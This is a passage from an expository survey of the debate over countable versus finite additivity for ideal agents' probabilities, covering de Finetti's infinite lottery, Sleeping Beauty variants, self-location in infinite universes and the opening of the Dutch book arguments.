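# Countable or finite additivity for the beliefs of ideal AI agents

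## What countable and finite additivity require

In probability theory, the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. If a die shows a two with probability 1/6 and a five with probability 1/6, it shows one or the other with probability 1/3. Nobody disputes this rule for a finite number of events. Mathematicians usually extend it to infinite lists of events, and call the extended rule countable additivity. But Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who did much to found the theory of probability as rational degree of belief, held that rational belief has to obey the rule only for finite lists. The difference matters only when an agent has beliefs about infinitely many possibilities at once, as ideal agents in decision theory and in the theory of AI usually do.

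To state the two rules exactly, start with a set Ω of states, each a full description of one way things could turn out. An event is a set of states. The events to which the agent gives probabilities form an algebra: if A and B are events, so are "not A" and "A or B". A probability function P gives every event a number no smaller than 0, with P(Ω) = 1, and it obeys at least finite additivity:

P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B have no state in common.

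Applying this repeatedly covers three events, or a million. Countable additivity is the further demand that, for any infinite sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … of mutually exclusive events whose union is also an event,

P(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ …) = P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

A probability that obeys the finite rule but breaks the infinite one is merely finitely additive. Neither camp wants a rule for uncountable collections, which are too large to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. A point chosen uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1 has probability 0 of landing on any particular spot, and Howson (2024) points out in *Beyond finite additivity* that continuous distributions would be impossible if uncountably many events that are each certain had to be certain together.

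Finite additivity alone guarantees that the probability of a union of countably many exclusive events is at least the sum of their probabilities. Let A be the union of the exclusive events A₁, A₂, …. For every n, the first n events together have probability P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ), which cannot exceed P(A) because their union lies inside A. The limit of these sums therefore cannot exceed P(A) either. So a finitely additive probability can violate countable additivity only by giving a union more than the sum of its parts.

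### Continuity

For a finitely additive P, countable additivity is equivalent to continuity, which is often easier to use. Continuity requires that P(Bₙ) goes to 0 whenever B₁ ⊇ B₂ ⊇ B₃ ⊇ … are events and no state belongs to all of them.

Countable additivity implies continuity. Every state in B₁ drops out at some stage, so B₁ is the union of the exclusive events "in B₁ but not B₂", "in B₂ but not B₃", and so on. By countable additivity, their probabilities form a series that adds up to P(B₁). Likewise, P(Bₙ) is the sum of that series from its nth term onward, which goes to 0 because the series converges. Conversely, continuity and finite additivity together imply countable additivity. If A is the union of exclusive events A₁, A₂, …, and Rₙ is the part of A outside the first n of them, finite additivity gives P(A) = P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) + P(Rₙ). The events Rₙ shrink to the empty set, so P(Rₙ)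 goes to 0 by continuity, and P(A) is therefore the sum of the probabilities of A₁, A₂, ….

Howson infers that if an agent with countably additive beliefs is certain of each proposition in an infinite list, it is also certain that they are all true. Finite additivity guarantees this only for finite lists.

### The infinite fair lottery

The standard example of a merely finitely additive belief is that every positive integer has the same probability of being drawn in a lottery. Finite additivity requires that probability to be 0, because if it were positive, the probabilities of enough integers would add up to more than 1. Every finite set of integers then also has probability 0, while the probability that some integer is drawn is 1. Countable additivity rules this belief out because, as *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) explains, the probabilities of all the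 integers would have to sum to 1, but an infinite sum of equal positive values diverges and a sum of zeros is 0.

Continuity also fails. The events "the winning number is above n" shrink to the empty set as n grows, because no number is above every n, but each of them has probability 1. The agent is certain of each ticket that it will lose, even though it is sure that one of them will win.

Beliefs can also violate countable additivity only partly. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, a number is drawn from the fair lottery, and if it lands tails, the number n is picked with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each n then has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, but these probabilities add up to only 1/2. Kōsaku Yosida and Edwin Hewitt proved in 1952 that every finitely additive measure splits in exactly one way into a countably additive part and a part that contains no nonzero countably additive part of its own.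 On the integers, the second part assigns 0 to each number.

Giving every ticket the same probability does not guarantee that the even numbers have probability 1/2, as one would expect. *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity* (Bingham, 2010) reports a comparison by Oliver Schirokauer and Joseph Kadane of three stricter notions of a uniform draw. The strictest requires a set's probability to equal its long-run share of the integers wherever that share exists. A weaker one requires only that shifting a set by one place leave its probability unchanged. The weakest requires only that, for every m, the numbers with a given remainder on division by m have probability 1/m. Each notion implies the weaker ones but is not implied by them.

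### An axiom of convenience

Countable additivity came into probability from measure theory, the mathematics of length and area that Henri Lebesgue founded in 1902, and Andrei Kolmogorov's monograph of 1933 made it standard. Kolmogorov stated it as a continuity axiom, which he added only after developing the finite theory. He conceded that its empirical meaning is almost impossible to explain, since any process one can observe yields only finitely many events. He regarded infinite models as idealisations and said that he limited himself arbitrarily to those that satisfy continuity because this had proved expedient. De Finetti had already rejected countable additivity as a general requirement. Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, traces the rejection to the second half of 1929, when de Finetti came to doubt limit arguments in his own work on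 random functions. After he published his objections in 1930, the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proposed to adopt countable additivity by definition and to deny a probability to the events that caused problems. De Finetti replied that "probability" already has a meaning, so one has to prove its properties rather than stipulate them. His own starting point was that no finite set of an agent's bets should guarantee a loss, and only finite additivity follows from that. Savage agreed with him in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, quotes Savage's view that countable additivity is better treated as "a special hypothesis in certain contexts" than as a postulate. Both men allowed probabilities to be countably additive and objected only to requiring it.

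### Existence without construction

For a fair lottery to exist as a mathematical object, every set of integers must have a probability. The obvious way to assign one is to take the share of the numbers 1 to n that belong to a set A and let n grow. The limit, if there is one, is called the density of A. A single number has density 0, the even numbers have density 1/2, and the multiples of 20 have density 1/20. But many sets have no density. *Purely finitely additive measures are non-constructible objects* (Lauwers 2010) gives the example of the numbers whose first digit is 1. Their share is 1/9 at n = 9, 99 and 999, rises to about 5/9 at n = 1999, and keeps swinging between roughly these two values as n grows.

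The sets that have a density don't form an algebra. Any set with exactly one number from each of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, … has density 1/2. The even numbers are one such set. Another contains the even member of each pair throughout one stretch of pairs, the odd member throughout the next, and so on, with each stretch ten times as long as the one before. The intersection of these two sets has no density.

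So one has to extend density to all sets, and there are two usual ways to do this. The first uses the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends linear functions from a smaller space to a larger one. *The dual space of ℓ∞* (Schermerhorn, 2023) explains the theorem in detail. Here the smaller space consists of the bounded sequences whose running averages converge, and the function is the limit of those averages. This function never exceeds the upper limit of the averages, which exists for every bounded sequence. The theorem extends the function to all bounded sequences while keeping it no greater than that upper limit. The probability of A is then the extended function's value on the sequence with a 1 at each member of A and a 0 elsewhere.

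The other way uses a free ultrafilter, a family of sets of integers that can be thought of as "large". No finite set is large, any set containing a large set is large, the overlap of two large sets is large, and exactly one of any set and its complement is large. Where the share of A swings between values, the ultrafilter determines the one value that the share stays close to on a large set of n. For the numbers that begin with 1, the result can range from 1/9 to 5/9, depending on the ultrafilter.

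Both methods rest on the Axiom of Choice, the assumption that one can select a member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for the selection. Lauwers proved that no other method can avoid it. Let μ be any finitely additive probability on all sets of integers that gives each number 0. For an infinite set A = {n₀ < n₁ < n₂ < …}, let A⁰ contain the integers from n₀ up to but not including n₁, from n₂ up to but not including n₃, and so on. Call A heavy if μ(A⁰) is above 1/2. Deleting n₀ from A swaps the blocks, so the old and new block sets together cover all but finitely many integers, and their probabilities add up to 1. Unless both probabilities are 1/2, exactly one of A and A without n₀ is heavy. If both are 1/2, A isn't heavy, but Lauwers thins it out in two ways whose block sets have probabilities adding up to 3/2, so at least one of those subsets is heavy. Every infinite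 set of integers therefore has both a heavy infinite subset and one that isn't heavy. Logicians call such a classification non-Ramsey, and Adrian Mathias had shown in 1977 that the usual axioms of set theory without Choice cannot prove that one exists.

This is an objection to an agent with an opinion about *every* set of integers, not to merely finitely additive beliefs as such. The sets we can build by combining finitely many remainder classes and then adding or removing finitely many integers form an algebra. We can calculate the density of each of these sets, and density on this algebra already violates countable additivity.

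### Expected value and lost limits

An agent that acts on its beliefs needs expected values, and finite additivity is enough to define them for bounded payoffs. To approximate the expected value of a bounded payoff g, the agent can divide the range of g into finitely many bands of width 1/2ⁿ, multiply the bottom of each band by the probability that g falls in it, and add the results. The total is off by at most 1/2ⁿ, so the totals converge as the bands narrow, and their limit is defined as the expected value. *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities* (Stinchcombe 1997) uses this definition. Under it, the expected value of two payoffs together is still the sum of their expected values.

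Without countable additivity, expectations and limits cannot always be exchanged. If the fair lottery pays 1 when the winning number is at most n and 0 otherwise, its expected value is 0 for every n. As n grows, the payoff on each ticket rises to 1 and stays there, so the limiting payoff is 1 on every ticket and has expected value 1. If ticket n instead pays 1/n, every ticket pays something, but the expected value is 0 because, for any positive amount, all but finitely many tickets pay less. De Finetti's 1930 paper has a related case. The chance that the 1/n payoff is below x is 1 for every positive x and 0 for x = 0, so its distribution function jumps by 1 at zero. In the standard theory, that jump would mean the payoff is certainly 0, but here the payoff is never 0.

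The best-known theorem that can fail without countable additivity is the strong law of large numbers, which says that in endless independent tosses of a coin the frequency of heads converges, with probability 1, to the chance p of heads. In de Finetti's counterexample, as Regazzini presents it, someone draws a number N from the fair lottery, tosses the coin N − 1 times, writes down one more head, and then writes tails forever. For any fixed k, N is above k with probability 1, so every statement about the first k tosses has exactly the probability it would have for an ordinary coin. The weak law therefore still holds, and so does a stronger finite statement: for any margin and any probability below 1, there is a toss n₀ such that, throughout any finite stretch of tosses from n₀ on, the frequency stays within that margin of p with at least that probability. But every sequence this procedure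 can produce ends in unbroken tails, so the frequency converges to 0 with probability 1. In variants of the example, the frequency swings between 0 and 1 forever or converges to a random value with any distribution one chooses.

The strong law is compatible with finite additivity, since the ordinary coin measure is finitely additive too. But under finite additivity alone, the probabilities of finite runs of tosses don't imply the law. The same is true of other theorems that hold "with probability one", including those Bayesians use to argue that agents with different starting beliefs will come to agree. Bingham cites strong laws proved in a finitely additive setting in the 1970s by Roger Purves and William Sudderth, and by Robert Chen. De Finetti's coin shows that such theorems must restrict the probabilities they cover.

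### Points at infinity

Adding states can always account for the missing probability. Stinchcombe shows that every finitely additive probability is the "trace" of a countably additive one on a larger space. For the lottery, the crudest attempt adds a single state ∞ and puts all the probability there. The resulting probability is countably additive, but the even and the odd numbers both converge to ∞, so their equal chances are lost.

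A better enlargement adds one new state for each free ultrafilter. Each event A gains the new states whose ultrafilters contain A, and the enlarged event keeps A's probability. A finite event gains no new states, so the single tickets together make up only the old integers. These now have probability 0, and all the probability lies on the added points. Because the new space is compact, an enlarged event can never be the union of infinitely many exclusive, non-empty enlarged events. Countable additivity therefore cannot fail on the enlarged events, and a standard theorem extends the probability to the other sets that the theory needs. Bingham quotes a reviewer who called a finitely additive measure a countably additive one "cheated on its domain".

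Expected values carry over unchanged, and the odd cases become ordinary. The payoff of 1/n, for example, is 0 at every added point, and all the probability is on those points, so its expected value of 0 is no longer strange. Stinchcombe acknowledges that the new space contains sets with no probability and may have peculiar mathematical properties, but suggests that the larger spaces are "truer" versions of the original. That is hard to accept for the lottery, because its rules guarantee that some numbered ticket wins, while in the enlarged model the probability of this is 0. The translation is mathematically exact, but an agent that took it literally would no longer believe that a numbered ticket will win.

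### Three ideal agents

Where the choice between countable and finite additivity matters depends on how one models the agent. Savage's agent chooses among acts, which are functions that assign an outcome to every state. Its probabilities come from its preferences, and countable additivity matters for acts with infinitely many different outcomes, such as the lottery that pays 1/n. A second model is a predictor that receives an endless stream of observations and at each step gives probabilities for the next one. De Finetti's coin is a belief of this kind. It agrees with an ordinary coin on every cylinder event, which is an event settled by some fixed number of first observations, but differs on tail events such as "heads occur infinitely often", which no finite number of observations settles. A third model is a reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences, such as those of arithmetic. Infinity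 enters this model through the words "some" and "all". The sentence "Some number has property F" acts as an infinite union of the claims that 1 has F, that 2 has F, and so on. The counterpart of countable additivity is the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of this sentence to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has F.

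## Infinite fair lotteries and infinite worlds

De Finetti's main argument for allowing merely finitely additive beliefs begins with a fair lottery on the positive integers. Suppose an agent knows only that exactly one ticket will win, and has no reason to favour any ticket over another. Treating all the tickets alike seems at least permissible, but countable additivity forbids it. Under any countably additive belief, the tickets' probabilities add up to 1, so for some n the agent must be more than 99% sure that one of the first n tickets will win, although infinitely many others are in the draw. De Finetti, whom Bartha quotes, objected that the axiom makes people assign "practically the entire probability to some finite set of events, perhaps chosen arbitrarily".

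It is also odd that countable additivity rules out a uniform belief about a countable infinity of tickets, since it permits one about a million tickets and one about the points of an interval. Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* that under finite additivity alone a uniform belief exists for any number of possibilities, finite or infinite.

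A common objection is that nobody could run such a lottery, because any physical process for picking an integer favours some numbers over others. Bartha answers that an agent can reasonably give every ticket the same probability even if the process is biased. Suppose the agent picks blindly between two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other tails 90% of the time. It knows that its coin is biased, but its probability for heads should still be 1/2. Likewise, for every mechanism that favours ticket 3 over ticket 8 there is another that swaps the two, and the agent may have no reason to think either mechanism more likely. Bartha concedes that this only moves the dispute to how the agent should weigh the mechanisms. If each mechanism has countably additive chances and the agent's beliefs about the mechanisms are also countably additive, its resulting beliefs about the tickets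 will be countably additive too, so they can't be uniform.

### Consistency as logic

In *De Finetti, Countable Additivity, Consistency and Coherence* (2008), Colin Howson recast de Finetti's complaint as a claim about logic. He took the rules of probability to be consistency conditions like those of deductive logic. Logic rules out believing both a sentence and its negation, but it doesn't determine which to believe. On this view, a rule that forces nearly all belief onto finitely many tickets, without any evidence about them, goes beyond consistency because it partly determines what to believe.

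Finite additivity fits this picture well because of a property of first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". Anything that follows from infinitely many first-order premises already follows from finitely many of them. So, as Howson observes, a finitely additive agent that is certain of each premise is also certain of the conclusion, even when there are infinitely many premises. In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014) he still thought de Finetti's reasons compelling. The fair lottery has strange effects when an agent learns from evidence, and Howson's response was to give up conditionalisation as a general rule. (Conditionalisation tells an agent that learns E to adopt its old probabilities conditional on E.)

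Howson's posthumous *Beyond finite additivity* still treats probability as logic but no longer allows the fair lottery. "Some ticket wins" is a disjunction of infinitely many claims, and first-order logic has no infinite disjunctions. In a logic that allows countably infinite conjunctions and disjunctions, the premises "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on together entail that no ticket wins, although no finite number of them do. An agent that believes the lottery is fair is certain of every premise and also certain that the conclusion is false. Howson therefore adds the rule that an agent certain of each claim in a countable list must be certain of their conjunction. This rule is weaker than countable additivity but still forbids the fair lottery.

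Under Howson's rule, an agent can become inconsistent merely by forming opinions about something new, which is awkward for a law of logic. In the partly fair draw, heads leads to the fair lottery and tails gives number n the chance 1/2ⁿ. An agent with opinions only about the winning number gives every ticket a positive probability and is certain only that some ticket wins, so it satisfies the rule while violating countable additivity. If it also has opinions about the coin, it breaks the rule, because it is certain for each n that "heads, and n wins" is false, yet it is not certain that the coin landed tails.

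Howson also has to explain why the rule stops at countable lists, since extending it to uncountable ones would rule out a uniform belief about where a dart will land. He answers that we can only measure the dart's position to within an interval, and a line divides into at most countably many intervals. But de Finetti could also appeal to the limits of observation to stop at finite lists, since nobody checks an infinite list of losing tickets.

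### Unions of any size

Seidenfeld and colleagues raise the same difficulty for countable additivity itself. A probability is completely additive if every union of events with probability 0 also has probability 0, however many events there are. Such a probability must be discrete, meaning that some countable set of points has probability 1, so a uniform belief about the dart is impossible. If the reasons for countable additivity support complete additivity equally well, they rule out too much. Seidenfeld and colleagues argue that the argument from betting losses has this problem, because someone with a uniform belief about the dart also loses for certain once an opponent may combine a bet on every point.

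In 2013 Kenny Easwaran proposed a reason that seems to support countable additivity and nothing stronger. His Comparative principle forbids a probability function if some rival probability function gives a higher probability to every cell of some partition. The fair lottery fails this test because it gives each ticket probability 0, while a rival can give ticket n probability 1/2ⁿ. In any other failure of countable additivity, the probabilities of the cells also add up to less than 1, and a rival can distribute the remainder among them. On a finite partition no rival can be higher on every cell, since both functions add up to 1. On an uncountable partition a rival that was higher on every cell would have to give positive probability to uncountably many exclusive events, which even finite additivity rules out. The principle is therefore equivalent to countable additivity.

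The reply from Seidenfeld and colleagues uses a construction that Stanisław Ulam published in 1930. It starts with a set of states of the smallest uncountable size and arranges subsets of it in a table with uncountably many rows and countably many columns. Sets in the same column do not overlap, and the sets in any one row together cover all but countably many states. Suppose a countably additive probability gives every state 0. The states that a row leaves out then have total probability 0, so the union of the sets in that row has probability 1. Since the row contains only countably many sets, at least one of them has positive probability. There are uncountably many rows but only countably many columns, so some column contains uncountably many sets with positive probability. These sets do not overlap, yet the probabilities of some finite number of them add up to more than 1, which is a contradiction.

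So if the agent has a probability for every set in the table, countable additivity forces its belief to be discrete. The same holds for the points of an interval unless the number of points is greater than the first weakly inaccessible cardinal, a size so large that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. The requirements of Easwaran's principle combine across many uncountable partitions, even though the principle looks harmless when applied to each one separately.

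Someone who wants both countable additivity and a uniformly random dart throw can have them by leaving some sets of points without a probability. This is standard in mathematics, where the uniform measure on an interval covers only the measurable sets, and it causes no problems in physics. It is more of a problem for Savage's theory, which treats every set of states as an event. A finitely additive agent can extend the uniform belief to every set of points, though this again relies on the Axiom of Choice.

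### Beliefs about sentences

De Finetti's lottery shows that countable additivity can exclude a particular belief, and Seidenfeld and colleagues add a case in which it excludes every belief. Their example uses a language with infinitely many simple sentences p₁, p₂, p₃, … that have no logical connection with one another. The events are the sentences built from these with "and", "or" and "not", and logically equivalent sentences count as the same event. Seidenfeld and colleagues adapt a 1985 theorem of M. Amer to prove that every finitely additive probability on these events violates countable additivity to the greatest possible extent.

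We can divide the simple sentences into blocks of 10, 20, 30 and so on. The first block has 2¹⁰ mutually exclusive conjunctions that each affirm or deny every sentence in it, so at least one of them has a probability of at most 1/2¹⁰. We choose that one, then a conjunction from the second block with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, and so on. The chosen probabilities add up to at most 1/2¹⁰ + 1/2²⁰ + 1/2³⁰ + … = 1/1023.

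Yet any sentence that every chosen conjunction entails is a tautology. Any sentence s mentions only finitely many simple sentences, so some chosen conjunction shares none of them with s and cannot entail s unless s is a tautology. Within the language, the disjunction of the whole list is therefore a tautology and has probability 1, although the probabilities of the conjunctions add up to less than 0.001. Adding to each conjunction the denial of all the earlier ones makes them mutually exclusive without raising the total. Longer blocks make the total as small as one likes.

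How much this counts against countable additivity depends on what an infinite "or" means. In the proof, it means the strongest sentence in the language that follows from each item. One can instead represent each sentence by the set of truth assignments that make it true, and let "or" be the union of these sets. Some assignments make all the chosen conjunctions false, so the union of the conjunctions' sets is not the whole space, and the violation disappears. On this reading, no finitely additive probability on the language can violate countable additivity, because no sentence's set is a union of infinitely many disjoint, non-empty sets that also represent sentences. The theorem is therefore a problem for countable additivity only if the agent's beliefs are limited to the sentences of the language.

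### Fairness without zeros

Bartha accepts that a lottery on the integers can be fair but denies that each ticket must have probability 0. He compares two propositions, A and B, by a trade in which the agent receives k dollars if A is true and pays one dollar if B is true. If the agent regards this trade as fair, k is its relative betting quotient for B compared with A, and B is k times as likely as A. For any two tickets, k is 1. The even-numbered tickets can have a quotient of 1/2 compared with the lottery as a whole. A single ticket has no quotient compared with the whole lottery, because any positive price for it is too high, and a price of 0 is too low for something that might win. On this account single tickets have no probabilities, so countable additivity does not apply to them. Bartha thinks probabilities should be countably additive where they exist.

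John Norton presented Bartha with a paradox that threatens any notion of fairness for infinitely many tickets. The even and the odd tickets should each have a probability of 1/2, and tickets 1, 5, 9, … should have 1/4. But if the tickets are relabelled so that those originally numbered 1, 5, 9, … receive all the odd numbers and the others receive the even ones, the same reasoning gives the original 1, 5, 9, … a probability of 1/2. Bartha concludes that relabelling is not always harmless. He proves that shifting all the numbers by a fixed amount and permuting finitely many tickets never lead to contradiction, and he allows only rearrangements that combine these two. Uniform belief about an interval has a similar limit, since squeezing half the interval into a quarter of it changes the probabilities. But a fair infinite lottery then depends on the order of the tickets as well as on the tickets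 themselves.

Refusing to give single tickets a probability also leaves out the definite attitude of an agent that gladly takes a free ticket but will not pay even a millionth of a cent for one. Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers have developed a theory that describes this attitude with an infinitesimal probability, which is greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n.

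One can construct such numbers from sequences of real numbers using a free ultrafilter. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree at a large set of positions, and one number is smaller than another if its sequence is smaller at a large set of positions. For any set of tickets, the fractions of the first 1, 2, 3, … tickets that belong to the set form a sequence, and the set's probability is the number this sequence represents. For ticket 5, the sequence is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5, 1/6, 1/7, …. Let α be the infinite number that the sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents. Every ticket, including ticket 5, then has probability 1/α, and any m tickets together have probability m/α. The whole lottery has probability 1, and every event that can happen has a positive probability.

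Some features of these probabilities reflect the ultrafilter and not the lottery. The even tickets have a probability of exactly 1/2 if the even positions form a large set, and 1/2 − 1/(2α) if the odd positions do, but nothing about the draw favours either answer. Shifting a set of tickets can also change its probability. The full set has probability 1, but adding 1 to every number gives the set of tickets from 2 onwards, which has probability 1 − 1/α. Rounding every probability to the nearest real number gives a merely finitely additive probability that assigns 0 to each ticket. Howson cites Alexander Pruss for the point that the lottery's strange effects on learning therefore return, up to an infinitesimal.

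Pruss also argued, in 2014, that infinitesimals are too small to be the chances in a fair lottery. If a second lottery gives ticket n the probability 1/2ⁿ, every ticket is more likely to win it than to win the fair lottery, where each ticket's chance is 1/α, even though each lottery has exactly one winner. This reasoning inspired Easwaran's Comparative principle, and it is the most serious objection to infinitesimals if one accepts that principle.

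But such fine distinctions also create a problem for the principle. Seidenfeld and colleagues consider a fair coin flip and a random number y, uniform on (0, 1]. Suppose that a possible outcome always counts as more likely than an impossible one, even when both have probability 0. Each outcome "heads and y" can be grouped with two tails outcomes, "tails and y/2" and "tails and y/2 + 1/2", so that every outcome belongs to exactly one group. Each group then has one possible outcome given heads and two given tails, and each of those two is as likely as the one given heads. So every group is more likely given tails than given heads, which the principle forbids. Grouping two heads outcomes with each tails outcome gives the opposite result. A defender can restrict the principle to differences in real-valued probability, and Pruss's comparison still works under that restriction, but the principle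 is then harder to present as an obvious truth about likelihood.

### Sleeping Beauty and infinitely many hypotheses

The problem of the fair lottery can arise for an agent even when no lottery takes place. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. All the awakenings feel the same, and Beauty knows the plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2 because she has learned nothing about the coin, while "thirders" answer 1/3 because tails produces twice as many awakenings.

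Jacob Ross argued in 2010 that the usual reasons for answering 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem support a general rule, which *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (Weatherson 2013) quotes as the Generalised Thirder Principle. Under this rule, Beauty's credence in each hypothesis must be proportional to its chance multiplied by the number of times she would wake if it were true. In Ross's problem case, hypothesis n has chance 1/2ⁿ, and Beauty wakes 2ⁿ times if it is true.

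| Hypothesis | Chance | Awakenings | Chance × awakenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1024 | 1 |

All the products are equal, so Beauty must find all the hypotheses equally likely. Each would get 1/10 if only the first ten were possible, and 1/1000 if only the first thousand were. With infinitely many, each must get 0, as in de Finetti's lottery. Her credence in hypothesis 1 falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 0 on waking, even though she expected to wake. If hypothesis n brought 3ⁿ awakenings instead, each hypothesis would have to be one and a half times as likely as the one before. Real-valued probabilities would again all be 0 and would not preserve these ratios, while relative quotients like Bartha's could represent them.

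Ross keeps both the thirder principle and countable additivity. He concludes that an agent in this position faces a rational dilemma, meaning that no beliefs it could hold would be fully rational. De Finetti would see the conflict as one more case in which countable additivity is too strong a requirement.

Weatherson tries to save the answer of 1/3 without the general principle. He proposes that Beauty's credences should match the chances both on the supposition that this is her first awakening and on the supposition that it is her last. The reason for the first condition is that the experimenters could toss the coin on Monday night, so if today is Monday, the toss is still to come and heads has a chance of 1/2. In the original puzzle, the two conditions make "Monday and heads", "Monday and tails" and "Tuesday and tails" equally likely, so each gets 1/3. But the conditions do not fix her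 credences in any awakenings between the first and the last. If tails brings three awakenings, the general principle gives heads 1/4, whereas Weatherson's conditions also allow 1/5 for heads and 1/5, 2/5 and 1/5 for the three days under tails.

In Ross's case these conditions allow countably additive beliefs. For example, Beauty can give "hypothesis n, first awakening" a credence of (2/5)/2ⁿ, give the last awakening the same credence, and, from hypothesis 2 on, divide that same amount among all the awakenings in between. Her credences in the hypotheses are then 2/5, 3/10, 3/20, 3/40 and so on, which add up to 1. But under hypothesis 10 she finds the first awakening as likely as the next 1,022 together, though she cannot tell any of them apart. De Finetti objected to treating lottery tickets unequally in this way, and Weatherson's argument requires a reason for doing so other than the wish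 to keep countable additivity.

A different reply, in *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings*, attributes the problem to the setup. Every hypothesis in Ross's case gives finitely many awakenings, but the expected number is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Suppose each awakening is a mild punishment, and two groups of scientists have each drawn a number of awakenings by Ross's rule. Beauty has chosen the first group. A judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to the second, and she accepts, because she knows nothing that distinguishes them. The judge then reveals the first group's number and lets her switch back if she accepts four times the halved sentence. That number is finite, while her expected sentence with the second group is infinite, so she accepts and ends up serving twice her original sentence.

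On this view, rational credences must give a finite expected number of awakenings, and the thirder principle doesn't contribute to the problem. The trades do show that infinite expectations can lead an agent to choose badly without any thirder reasoning. But they work only if Beauty minds each further awakening as much as the last. If there were a limit to how bad a sentence could be for her, she could avoid the trap, but the thirder principle would still require her to give all the hypotheses equal credence. Ross's conflict is about what she should believe, so limiting her preferences doesn't remove it.

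### Equal credence in an infinite universe

Cosmology may put real agents in a similar position. Bostrom writes in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (2002) that standard Big Bang cosmology implies infinitely many planets if the universe is open or flat and has the simplest topology. An agent that knew the whole layout of such a universe might still not know which inhabitant it was. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) discusses Center Indifference, a principle for beliefs about who and when one is. A centre is a particular person at a particular time in a particular world, and the principle gives any two centres in the same world the same prior probability.

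If a world has a countable infinity of equally probable centres, each must have probability 0, like a ticket in the infinite lottery. Countable additivity then gives the world itself probability 0. An agent that accepts both countable additivity and equal probabilities for centres in the same world must therefore be certain from the outset that it does not live in such a world, however strongly later evidence might support one. Halfers face this problem as much as thirders do, since it arises from how the agent divides its credence within a single world. The objection that no mechanism could pick an integer fairly has little force here, because no process selects which inhabitant the agent is.

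Beliefs about events elsewhere face the same pressure. *Against countable additivity* describes a hypothetical universe whose centre has always produced new stars at regular intervals, which then drift outwards. Each star keeps producing planets, so older stars have more. Today exactly one planet exploded. It would be odd to think the explosion more likely to have happened at one of the 100 youngest stars than at one of the next 100, which have more planets. But under countable additivity, the probabilities for successive groups of 100 stars must add up to 1, so they must shrink towards 0. The agent therefore has to believe that, far enough out, groups with more planets are less likely to contain the explosion.

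Abandoning countable additivity lets the agent assign equal credences but does not determine how likely any observation is. Pruss (2013) describes the difficulty in *The Measure Problem*. Of the infinitely many observers who share the agent's situation, infinitely many will see some result E and infinitely many will not. The two infinities are the same size, so counting observers gives no ratio, and any ratio taken from a list of them depends on the order of the list. If the observers stand in a row and two who see E always precede one who does not, it is natural to give E a probability of 2/3. Listing the same observers so that the two kinds alternate gives 1/2. This is Norton's relabelling paradox again. If the agent follows Bartha and treats the arrangement in space as significant, it recovers 2/3, but its belief then depends on the geometry of the universe as well as on equal treatment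 of observers.

The choice between countable and finite additivity affects how an agent can test theories of an infinite universe. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) observe in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* that a theory seems less credible if it implies that almost everyone who performs an experiment gets a result that we did not get. But if infinitely many experimenters get our result and infinitely many do not, "almost everyone" has no meaning without a measure over the experimenters. Dorr and Arntzenius develop a Bayesian framework for such comparisons that includes worlds with infinite populations, and use it to make sense of how cosmologists reason about those worlds.

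One can also deny that rationality requires indifference between locations. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that the indifference principle is not an a priori rule of rationality, partly because of Bertrand's paradox, in which different descriptions of the same random choice lead to different uniform probabilities. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* also points out that, given some assumptions about evidence, Center Indifference can turn ordinary scientific support for a theory with many centres into a reason for scepticism. An agent that rejects the principle can keep countable additivity by spreading its credence unevenly over its possible locations. But some finite set of those locations must then receive at least 99% of its credence, and in a universe that looks much the same everywhere, the evidence does not indicate which set that should be.

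## Sure-loss and accuracy arguments

Ernest Adams in 1962 and Jon Williamson in 1999 argued that a uniform belief about lottery tickets commits an agent to losing money whatever happens. They used the same kind of betting argument de Finetti had used to justify finite additivity, but allowed infinitely many bets. If they are right, the belief is hard to defend, however natural it may seem.

### De Finetti's coherence theorem

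De Finetti's agent names a price P(A) for each event A. At that price it must be willing both to buy and to sell a bet that pays 1 if A happens and nothing otherwise. An opponent then picks finitely many events A₁, …, Aₙ and a stake αᵢ for each. The agent buys αᵢ bets on Aᵢ if αᵢ is positive and sells them if αᵢ is negative, so its balance at the end is

α₁(I(A₁) − P(A₁)) + … + αₙ(I(Aₙ) − P(Aₙ)),

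where I(A) is 1 if A happens and 0 if it doesn't. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that costs the agent at least some fixed positive amount in every state. Prices are coherent if the opponent cannot make a Dutch book from finitely many bets. De Finetti proved that prices on an algebra of events are coherent exactly when they form a finitely additive probability.

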